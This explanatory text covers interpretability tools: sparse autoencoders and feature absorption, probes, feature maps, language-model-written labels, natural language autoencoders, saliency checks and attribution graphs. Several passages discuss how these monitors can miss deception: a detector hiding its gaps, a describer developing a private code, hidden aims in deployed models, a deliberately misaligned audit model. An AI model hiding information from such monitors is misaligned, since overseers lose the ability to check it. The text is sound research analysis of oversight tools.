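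Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes for GPT-2. In a dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in one half that size, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". They conclude that no dictionary size is likely to produce a complete list of basic features, and suggest trying several sizes. Users could therefore mistake a long list of features on a screen for a complete inventory of the model's concepts.

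Absorption is worse because it affects features that seem to work. Chanin and colleagues examined a feature that appeared to detect words starting with "S". It activated on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell "short". A separate feature for the word "short" encoded the word's first letter instead.

This happens because the penalty is lower for one combined feature than for two separate ones. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and that the activations for "short" contain one unit of each. Using both features gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them, with a strength of √2, rebuilds the same activations with a penalty of about 1.41. Combining features lowers the penalty in this way whenever a specific concept always comes with a general one, as "short" always comes with "starts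 with S".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with an experiment on the real model. Switching off the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" part of that feature, switching off the rest had no significant effect. They found absorption in every sparse autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published, and it was more common in larger and sparser ones.

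This may be the most serious known fault for oversight. A dashboard might show a feature that appears to detect deception, with dozens of convincing examples. If more specific features have absorbed some kinds of deception, the apparent detector won't activate on them, and the examples won't reveal the gap because they only show cases in which the feature was active. Researchers are working on repairs. *C²R* (2026), for instance, penalizes spreading one concept over several features during training. Until such a repair proves reliable, an interface should not present an inactive feature as evidence that a concept is absent.

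### The unexplained remainder and the random baselines

A sparse autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly. No feature represents the difference h − ĥ, so a display of features leaves it out. In Leask and colleagues' series of autoencoders for GPT-2, increasing the dictionary from 768 to 98,304 features lowered the average squared error from 2.72 to 1.14. The first doubling reduced the error by 18% and the last by only 6%, so adding features looks like an inefficient way to remove the remaining error.

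A small remainder doesn't guarantee the right features either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this with artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. In their more realistic setting, where some directions appeared much more often than others, four types of sparse autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all of the recovered directions were among the most frequent. If real models behave similarly, sparse autoencoders are most likely to miss rare features, which an auditor looking for rare behaviour may need.

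In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues used real language models and forced the feature directions to stay close to random starting points. These constrained versions did about as well as normal ones on standard tests. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on how well a text description predicts when a feature activates, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted changes to the model's answers.

This result is slightly weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than it seems, because training could still change the directions substantially. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), but it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a target at right angles to that starting point. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the explained variance of one type of autoencoder fell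 from 0.85 to 0.58, and targeted changes also worked less well. They describe their work as a critique of the tests, not a judgment of sparse autoencoders.

Even with completely random directions, the best single feature identified concepts such as a text's sentiment or topic with an accuracy of 0.70, the same as in the normal version. This is probably because some of the tens of thousands of features will match almost any concept by chance. A user who searches a large dictionary for a concept will therefore nearly always find a plausible feature.

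### Directions from two sets of examples

If the user already knows what to look for, there may be no need for a dictionary. The simplest alternative is to collect two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as French and English versions of the same questions, and subtract the average activations:

v = (average of h over the first set) − (average of h over the second set)

The result v is a direction, and vᵀh measures how far a new input leans towards the first set. An interface can show this as a single number or bar. TCAV, a 2018 method that Kerrigan and colleagues describe, did something similar for image models. It found directions for concepts the user had defined in advance, then measured how those directions related to the model's predictions.

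These contrast directions are hard to outperform on the tasks they are built for. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports a benchmark on making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. A contrast direction scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the same kind of contrast between sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two settings used different layers, so the features may not account for the whole difference.

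Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled activations, show a similar advantage. None of the sparse autoencoders that Chanin and colleagues tested matched a probe at identifying first letters. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a probe predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with a score of 0.925, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No single feature passed the researchers' validation tests for that task.

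Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe text classification experiments in which sparse autoencoder features beat a simple baseline, although a stronger baseline reduced the apparent advantage in another study. To justify using a sparse autoencoder for a known concept, a designer should probably show that it beats both a probe and a contrast direction.

A contrast direction picks up every difference between the two sets of prompts, so if the French prompts are also more formal, v will partly measure formality. Matching the prompts closely helps, but matching them on everything is difficult. Somebody also has to think of the concept first. A panel that shows a chatbot's estimate of its user's age can therefore use a contrast direction or a probe, but an auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a model needs something to browse. Sparse autoencoders seem to make most sense for browsing,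 with a probe or a contrast direction to check anything important that turns up.

### Searching, ranking and filtering

People need the interface's help to browse features. Looking at each of the 30 million features behind the Dallas example for ten seconds would take more than nine years without a break.

*ConceptViz* starts by searching about 426,000 features of Gemma-2-2B, 16,384 for each of the model's 26 layers, for those that match the user's query. A language model has already written a short description of every feature. The tool converts the descriptions and the query into lists of 3,072 numbers that reflect their meaning, then finds the descriptions closest to the query. To recommend a layer, it counts how many of the top 10, top 100 and top 1,000 matches come from each layer, ranks the layers on each count, and averages each layer's three ranks.

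The search depends on accurate descriptions, and the next section covers how to produce and test them. In one example, a user found a feature described as "references to plants and plant-related topics". The tool compares how strongly sample texts activate a feature with how well they fit its description, and it flagged a text that activated this feature strongly but fit the description poorly. The text used "plant" to mean a factory, so the feature apparently responded to the word itself and not just to vegetation.

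Twelve computer science students who already knew something about sparse autoencoders tried *ConceptViz*. Their average ratings for different aspects of the tool ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5. One task was to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions", but the study doesn't report how many students found a suitable one or how they would have done with another tool.

SAEfarer, the tool that Kerrigan and colleagues built for their news classifier, relies on ranking. The classifier sorts articles into world news, sport, business, and science and technology. A user who wants to know why it mistakes technology articles for business articles can rank each feature by

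(technology articles with the feature that the model labels "business") ÷ (all articles with the feature)

This ranking doesn't depend on descriptions, so a feature with a bad label can still rank first. However, it favours features that appear in few articles. A feature that appears in only two, both misclassified in this way, would score 100%. SAEfarer helps by showing how common each feature is.

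Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge two other limitations. The ranking treats weak activations like strong ones, although weak ones are often less meaningful. For example, one feature responded strongly to the Space Shuttle but also weakly to "shuttled" in an article unrelated to space. The ranking is also based only on correlation, so a feature may accompany an error without causing it.

Five PhD students working on interpretability or explainability each used SAEfarer on the news classifier for half an hour. On average, they rated its usability 79 out of 100, which counts as "good". They also asked to see whole articles, because the short excerpts didn't always show whether the model was wrong or the article was mislabelled. Some had trouble reproducing a feature's behaviour with their own text, and one said the tool "will be limited by the quality of the SAEs". These limitations seem more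 important than the usability score. Neither this study nor the one on *ConceptViz* reports how often participants reached correct conclusions about the model.

Filtering is a third way to shorten the list, but there is reason to be careful about hiding features without a readable meaning. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the weights of two Gemma-2 models to check which features push the model towards a coherent set of words, such as "trust", "trusted" and "distrust". Only about a quarter did, although the exact share depends on the chosen cut-offs.

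A feature that fails this test may still have a describable meaning. It may also do a different job, such as directing attention to particular positions in the text. Liu and Deng switched off features that their analysis had linked to this role. For those that determine which positions a given position attends to, the typical effect on attention was at least 43 times that of switching off a comparable feature. In the Gemma models, features without a coherent set of words generally had stronger links to attention than features with one. Filtering for readability could therefore remove much of what directs the flow of information through the model.

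### Maps and their distortions

A map needs neither a search query nor an outcome to rank by, so it appeals to someone who wants an overview. Carter and colleagues published an early example, the activation atlas, in 2019. They ran a million images through GoogLeNet, took activations from a layer and arranged them on a plane with similar ones close together. They divided the plane into a grid and drew a feature visualisation for the average activation in each cell. The atlas showed on one page the range of things a layer could represent, but averaging blurred whatever was rare within a cell.

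*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents Concept Explorer, a tool that maps 36,864 learned features of the small language model SmolLM2. A language model describes each feature from the 16 text excerpts that activate it most, and the map places features with similar descriptions close together. To avoid showing thousands of points at once, the tool first displays a smaller set of representative features called landmarks. Selecting a landmark reveals the features around it at a more detailed level.

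Marcílio-Jr and Eler expanded one landmark, for markers and symbols, into 20 features, with separate clusters for programming symbols, placeholder marks and list separators. They also found a rare feature for dashes and list markers inside a punctuation cluster. Both examples come from the developers' own use of their tool. They did not test it with other users, so there is no evidence yet on whether the map helps people find things that a search would miss.

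Any such map has to distort distances. Take four features whose directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Every pair is √2, or about 1.41, apart. Four points on a flat page can't all be the same distance from each other. If they sit at the corners of a square with sides of 1.41, the two diagonal pairs are 2 apart, which is 41% too far. *ConceptViz* maps thousands of features from 3,072 dimensions to two, so most distances on its map will be wrong to some degree.

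Like many such tools, it uses the UMAP algorithm, which identifies each point's nearest neighbours (15 in this case) and keeps them close together where possible. UMAP preserves larger distances less accurately, so the width of a gap between two clusters is a poor measure of how different they are. One student in the *ConceptViz* study noticed that the map didn't always separate relevant features from irrelevant ones.

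UMAP can misplace even close neighbours. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows two features related to music albums that are nearest neighbours in the original space, but whose closeness the UMAP map distorts. The paper's tool adds a second view, a graph called a ball mapper. The tool covers the features with overlapping balls of a chosen radius in the original space, draws each ball as a node and links two nodes if their balls share a feature. A link therefore reflects proximity in the original space, although the graph changes with the radius. In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, UMAP showed two large clusters where the graph showed many smaller ones. The paper gives examples like these but reports no user study.

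A further problem with *ConceptViz* and Concept Explorer is that they position features by their descriptions, not by their directions in the model. Two features with similar descriptions will be neighbours even if the model uses them in different ways, and a feature with a wrong description will be in the wrong neighbourhood. This matters most when people use position as a clue. Concept Explorer suggests looking for rare concepts among points far from any dense group, but a point may be isolated because of the flattening or an oddly worded description. Before drawing conclusions from a feature's position, a user should be able to see the feature's nearest neighbours in the original space and how often it activates.

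## Giving each unit a meaning people can read

A sparse autoencoder represents each feature as a direction with an index number, which people can't interpret on their own. A display can show the texts on which the feature is most active, a label that a language model wrote after reading those texts, or the tokens that the feature makes more likely. For feature 9,569 in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, those tokens include "perfect" and "flawless". For an image classifier, a program can generate a picture. The newest option is to skip the features and describe a whole activation in a few sentences.

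### Pictures instead of words

Feature visualisation starts from random noise. A program calculates how a neuron's activation a would change with each pixel of the image x, then adjusts all the pixels a little and repeats:

x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

Here η is a small step size. In practice, the program also needs constraints that stop the image from turning into speckle. Olah and colleagues used this method to avoid spurious correlations, since an optimised image should contain only what raises the activation. Photographs of dogs, for example, often contain grass, so the photographs that most activate a floppy-ear detector might all show grass.

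Their semantic dictionary pairs each activation with such a picture. Applying it at every position in a photograph gives a grid of pictures showing roughly what the network detects in each place. The pictures don't show how strong the activations are, so Olah and colleagues also scaled each cell by strength. The grids show edges in earlier layers, and more complex shapes and parts of objects in later ones.

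Words can miss details such as how droopy an ear is, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* notes that some familiar sights have no good name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. A network may also learn concepts that are alien to people, and the paper expects language to fail entirely for these. A label would presumably substitute the nearest familiar concept, and the viewer would have no way to notice.

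This argument assumes that people read the pictures correctly. In 2021, Borowski and colleagues tested this by showing people reference images for a unit in GoogLeNet and asking which of two new photographs activated it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. People were right 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with the intended baseline, photographs that strongly activated the unit.

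Zimmermann and colleagues then tested whether optimised images help people understand what causes an activation. They asked participants which of two patches would change a unit's activation more if it were covered. Participants were right 60% of the time without reference images, 68% with optimised images, and 66–67% with alternatives such as photographs. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine image models and found none easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was then almost a decade old. Olah and colleagues had chosen GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, so a semantic dictionary for another network may well be harder to read than theirs.

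Optimised images can also fail to show how a unit normally behaves, because optimisation may produce images unlike those the network usually processes.

Real examples can mislead too. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2021 that a neuron in the language model BERT could seem to represent one simple concept when judged by the sentences that activated it most in one dataset, and a different concept when judged by those in another. They called this an interpretability illusion and attributed it partly to each dataset covering only a narrow part of English. Designers should therefore take examples from several datasets and include some that activate the unit only weakly.

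### Labels written by a language model

People can't read examples for millions of features, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents an open-source pipeline in which language models write descriptions of the features and help evaluate them. OpenAI researchers had automated the basic procedure in 2023 for neurons in GPT-2. One model reads the excerpts that most activate a unit and briefly describes what they share. A model then uses the description to predict where the unit will be active in other text, and a program scores the description by comparing these predictions with the real activations. The newer pipeline adds five scoring techniques.

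A good score shows that the label predicts activity on texts like those in the test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) repeats the OpenAI researchers' caveat that the score cannot distinguish what a unit represents from something that merely correlates with it. The label of the "plant" feature in *ConceptViz*, for instance, would have scored well if every test text had been about gardening. Bolukbasi and colleagues found much the same problem, but here a language model makes the mistake before any person sees the unit.

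Results from 2026 add further reasons for caution. Korznikov and colleagues found that features held close to random directions scored almost as well as normal ones, which suggests that a label can be accurate even if the model makes little use of the feature. Liu and Deng object that a label based on the texts that activate a feature cannot specify what changes in the model's computation when the feature is switched off. They also cite evidence that giving the labelling model more context can make its descriptions vaguer.

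Another limitation of automatic scores is that they measure how well a language model can use a label, whereas Borowski and colleagues measured what people concluded from a display. A label could score well with a language model and still mislead the person reading it.

### The tokens a unit points to

The logit lens, the method behind the grid in PatchLens, takes a language model's final scoring step and applies it early, to the list h from a middle layer:

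token scores = Norm(h) W_U

Norm is the model's final rescaling step, and W_U is the matrix the model normally uses to score tokens. Replacing h with a feature's direction φ gives the tokens that the feature promotes. For one feature in Gemma-2-9B, the top tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice". Liu and Deng also find the tokens that a feature responds to, by comparing the weights that activate the feature with the model's representation of each input token.

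The more useful list can depend on the layer. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features promote a coherent set of tokens, but more than half do in the final layer. Coherent sets of input tokens are more common in the early layers and become negligible after the first third of the model. A dashboard that lists only promoted tokens would therefore make this model's early layers look meaningless. Showing both lists would be better, though neither will be informative for many features in the middle layers.

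Unlike most labels, these lists have passed a causal test. Liu and Deng switched off features with coherent tokens, one at a time, and measured the change in the score of the token each feature was most closely tied to. For comparison, they switched off another feature of matched size that was active at the same position but had no coherent tokens. Switching off the feature with coherent tokens had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for these features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the others.

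The main limitation is that the vocabulary consists of words and pieces of words, so no single token can express that a model is repeating an answer it worked out earlier and ignoring its calculator's result.

### From an activation to prose and back

Free text can express such things. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes in detail the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic released in May 2026. The paper takes almost the opposite view to that of 2018, treating natural language as inherently expressive, at least compared with a fixed list of features. A person can read an NLA's output directly, and other language models can search or summarise it.

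An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from the one under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt with the instruction to describe an activation h. The program rescales h and substitutes it for the list of numbers that normally represents a placeholder token in the prompt. The verbaliser then writes a description z, usually four or five short passages.

The second model, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the description but never receives the original activation. A learned linear conversion turns its internal state at the last token into an estimate ĥ of the activation. The reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained:

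FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. If always guessing h̄ gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

Copies of the original model cannot do these jobs at first, and the verbaliser produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 many snippets of text and asked it what a language model would have to be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Training both halves of the NLA on the resulting summaries typically brought the score to 0.3–0.4.

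In the main stage of training, the verbaliser writes descriptions of an activation, and the training program rewards those that lead to better reconstructions. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to predict activations from the descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to its initial style, because nothing else in the objective requires readable text.

The finished NLAs for three Claude models scored 0.6–0.8, meaning that 20–40% of the variance was lost in the conversion to English and back. This gives a rough estimate of how much words fail to capture, though some of the loss may come from an imperfect reconstructor.

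Researchers find the method attractive because it can point to things they might not have thought to check. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to a message in English. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, and before the only obvious cue in the message, the word "vodka". Changing "vodka" to "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and later found examples that paired prompts translated into English with responses still in the original language. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports better results in an audit of a deliberately misaligned model.

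### Why reconstruction does not establish truth

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the activation. For example, a description might include two claims about a state, that it is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstruction, in which case deleting the second would not lower the score. Replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score only if the new wording moved the reconstruction away from the target. Researchers could distinguish these versions by altering the state and observing the output, as in the Dallas example.

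Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't require true descriptions, but they have some evidence that truth helps. Deleting a true claim about the input text damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. However, deleting a false claim related to the text also did more damage than deleting an unrelated false one. Šekrst and Geld infer that the reconstructor rewards closeness to the right activation, and that true claims do well because they tend to be closest. This seems the better explanation, since a reward for truth wouldn't favor one false claim over another. The test was also noisy, and it didn't cover claims about the model's reasoning, which an auditor most needs to trust.

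The starting summaries also affect the descriptions. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which NLAs with different starting summaries, including one deliberately false set, reached similar reconstruction accuracy but produced descriptions that differed in plausibility.

Editing a description is a more direct test. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version of the description, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house".

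Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show a causal connection, but argue that this doesn't establish what kind of state is involved. In a similar experiment, the description referred to a reward for even numbers, and editing it to refer to a penalty instead made the model choose odd numbers more often. The state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards certain answers, and all three would respond to the edit in the same way.

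*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) separates these issues by judging each claim in a description individually. It checks whether the claim is true of the activation, but not whether the claim describes what the model then does with that activation.

### Invented details

Some descriptions are plainly wrong about the text. In the rabbit example, the NLA's output included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the couplet. In an example from Lek and colleagues about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, the NLA's description gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell in one passage.

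To measure how common this is, they had a language model split descriptions into separate claims and compare each with the source text. In descriptions from the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. These figures probably overstate the share of false claims, because an accurate claim about something the open model has inferred or plans to write also counts as unsupported if it isn't in the text. The invented names are still errors.

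The same descriptions contain a lot of correct information. A language model that saw only the description could pick the real continuation of the text from ten options 97–99% of the time, and could identify properties such as topic or tense with 79–86% accuracy.

Lek and colleagues also used a harder test with pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A description that mentions only the lending of a book doesn't show who lent it. When they retrained NLAs for three open models, the descriptions became better at separating such pairs, but the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing faults also tended to rise as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their own NLAs. The disagreement is hard to resolve because the two teams used different models and judges, but neither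 found that unsupported claims became less common as reconstruction improved.

A possible reason is that the standard reward does not reflect some useful information. Suppose an activation could point north, south, east or west, and a description correctly narrows this to east or west. The average of east and west is zero, as is the average of all four, so the reconstructor's best guess stays at zero and the description gets no reward. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description. If the noisy copy points roughly north-east, the description now helps by ruling out north, leaving east.

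This change reduced the share of unsupported claims from 78% to 61% for Gemma-3-12B and from 84% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B, while overall usefulness stayed similar. Most claims still lacked support. Lek and colleagues caution that a richer reward does not guarantee that claims are supported by the text or that they faithfully describe the model's computation.

### Reading an activation or guessing from the text

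A description could also be accurate without revealing much about the model's internals. In the usual form of this objection, which *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls "text inversion", the describing model may just rewrite the text that the target model is processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that their NLAs sometimes quote the input but cannot copy all of it, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts could be longer. They also concede that further training could make the problem worse.

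*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* offers some evidence that the descriptions do more than copy. It examines models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. Descriptions contained the secret word at 14–27% of positions. However, a good reader might guess "moon" from the hints alone, so the result doesn't fully rule out guessing.

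*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raised a related concern before Anthropic released NLAs. It achieved strong results on a common test of methods that describe activations in words, without access to the target model's internals. The descriptions often reflected the describing model's own knowledge of the world. Starting the verbaliser as a copy of the target should reduce the mismatch between the two models' knowledge, but the verbaliser can still make inferences that the target never made. A fair test would compare an NLA with a language model that reads only the text.

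Another risk is a private code, in which ordinary wording carries information that only the reconstructor can decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their order and translating them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, so they found little sign of a code. They still think enough training would probably produce one.

### Reading for themes, and the cost

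Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading NLA descriptions for their themes and not relying on single claims. In their tests, a description of a text about Korean history might correctly identify the Joseon dynasty but name a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were true more often than isolated ones. The researchers also recommend confirming anything important by another method. In one example, a rigged calculator returned 492, but the model reported 491. The descriptions suggested that the model was using an answer it had worked out earlier, and an attribution graph supported this.

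Šekrst and Geld think this advice is most useful in cases where people need it least. Researchers could check the calculator case with other tools, but nobody can look up whether a deployed model has a hidden aim. This may be too pessimistic, because researchers can also run interventions on a deployed model, even if the results leave several interpretations open. But Šekrst and Geld are right that presentation matters. Anthropic introduced NLAs to the public as turning "Claude's thoughts into text", and they worry that a regulator might treat a description as testimony, or a missing description as proof of innocence. Each of these NLAs reads only one layer, so a concept missing from its descriptions may still be present elsewhere in the model.

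An interface could reduce such mistakes by placing each description beside the source text, marking claims that the text contradicts, and showing how often a claim recurs at nearby tokens. It should present claims about the model's reasoning as hypotheses until someone tests them.

The computation an NLA requires limits how much of a conversation it can cover. For Gemma-3-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage of NLA training took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 chips each. An auditor may not have to repeat this training for every variant of a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused NLAs on lightly modified versions of the original models, and reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model.

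Running an NLA also takes a lot of compute, since it writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. The descriptions for a transcript of that length would total about five million tokens. No auditor would read all of that, so the interface would have to show a selection, or a summary written by another language model, which could add its own errors.

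## Showing how the units produce an output

Once the units have readable meanings, a viewer will want to know which of them led to the answer. The attribution formula behind the GoogLeNet figure, a × ∂y/∂a, estimates each unit's contribution by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the output changes with that activation. This works well if the output is a weighted sum. For y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ with both inputs at 1, the attributions are 2 and 3, which add up to the output of 5. The estimates are less accurate when units only have an effect in combination.

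### Dividing the credit

If y = x₁x₂ and both inputs are again 1, the gradient for x₁ is x₂, which is 1, so x₁ receives an attribution of 1 × 1 = 1. x₂ also receives 1, by the same calculation. The attributions add up to 2, but the output is 1. Each gradient is calculated with the other input held at 1, so both inputs get full credit for an output they produce together.

An alternative is to start with both inputs at 0, add them one at a time, and credit each with the change it causes. Adding x₁ first leaves y at 0, and adding x₂ then raises it to 1, so x₂ gets all the credit; in the opposite order, x₁ does. The credits now add up to the right total, but how they are divided depends entirely on the order, an effect researchers call path dependence.

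Integrated gradients, the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids choosing an order by raising all the inputs together, in a straight line from a baseline x̄ to their actual values x:

attribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × (average of ∂y/∂xᵢ along the line)

In the example, the gradient for x₁ rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the line, so its average is ½, and each input gets ½. The paper proves that no other path method always gives equal credit to inputs that play the same role. But as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, proofs of this kind fix the type of method and the path in advance. The credit also depends on the baseline, since starting from x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 would give x₂ all the credit again.

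Dividing an output equally between two inputs can hide how they combine, which a viewer needs to know. When both inputs are 1, y = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and y = x₁x₂ both output 1, and each input is assigned ½. Setting one input to 0 would halve the first output but reduce the second to 0. A display of the assigned shares would show two equal bars for both functions.

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah and colleagues considered whether such interactions make attribution fundamentally flawed. They argued that attribution between adjacent layers is well founded because the mapping between them is essentially linear, so the path makes little difference. For layers further apart, they found attributions between high-level features and the output much more consistent than attributions to the input. The first argument follows from the mathematics, but the second is based on their experience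 rather than on measurements.

### Saliency maps and their sanity checks

In 2018, the most common display of attributions was the saliency map. Olah and colleagues criticised its limited interface and doubted that pixels were the right unit. A pixel means little without its neighbours, its value changes with brightness or contrast, and it is far removed from a concept like "Labrador retriever". They preferred attribution between hidden layers. In one of their interfaces, a viewer can click on a detector to see which lower-layer detectors contributed most to it and which higher-layer detectors it supports most.

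A more basic worry is that a saliency map may have little to do with the network it supposedly explains. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this in two ways. In one, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the top layer and working down, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that is useful for debugging should change in both cases.

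Maps of the plain gradient and maps from a method called GradCAM did change. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. In the first test, its maps stayed almost the same no matter how much of the network was random. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in an image without a trained model.

With integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a map of a bird still looked like a bird after several more blocks of layers had been randomized. The bird stayed recognizable because multiplying by the input carries the outlines of the image into the map. If an interface shows only the strength of the attributions and not their sign, a viewer could easily accept an explanation of a network whose upper layers have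 random weights.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images had affected the results. If a digit is the only object in an image, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it, and so agree even if the method is sound. They trained a network on pairs of pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, in which only one picture determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both pictures for an untrained one.

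This shows that the method can respond to what a network has learned. The finding doesn't help someone looking at an ordinary photograph of one centred object, because the maps may still look alike. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the checks may be too weak to choose between methods, since both methods they tried pass on suitable images.

### Building an attribution graph

Attribution graphs show features instead of pixels, and they include the intermediate steps that a saliency map leaves out. Anthropic published the method in March 2025, together with the study of the Dallas sentence. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build these graphs.

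They begin by training a substitute for the model's MLP steps. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a list of activations, but a transcoder takes what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, so its features stand in for part of the computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

aˡ = σ(W_encˡ hˡ)

ŷˡ = W_dec^(1→l) a¹ + W_dec^(2→l) a² + … + W_dec^(l→l) aˡ

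Here hˡ is the model's state at layer l, aˡ is the feature activations there, and ŷˡ is the predicted MLP output. Allowing features to write to later layers shortens the graph. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed this chain into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may hide steps that the model takes. Here it hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other.

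Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacements for a small 18-layer research model on prompts that excluded easy cases, and the best one gave the same next token as the original on only 50% of them. They therefore built a more exact version for each prompt. They added the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs as an error term, and froze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The result reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly, though not necessarily by the same mechanism.

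The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active features at each position, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. An edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) the rate at which the target's input rises with it. This is activation times gradient again, but the frozen model makes the direct connections between features linear, so the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input. If a Texas feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, and a "capital" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4, they contribute 1.5 and 0.8 (these numbers are invented).

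Freezing attention still leaves the problem of dividing credit. An attention head's output from a position is the product of how strongly it attends to that position and the information there. Freezing makes the first factor constant, so the second gets all the credit, as x₂ did when it came last. The graph can therefore show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the source token.

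A complete graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the next step is pruning. The program rescales the edges into each node so that their absolute values add up to 1, and collects them in a table A. It then adds up paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

Suppose Dallas features supply half of the input to Texas features, which supply 40% of the input to "Austin". That path has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A direct edge of 0.1 from Dallas to "Austin" would bring the total influence to 0.3. By default, the program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

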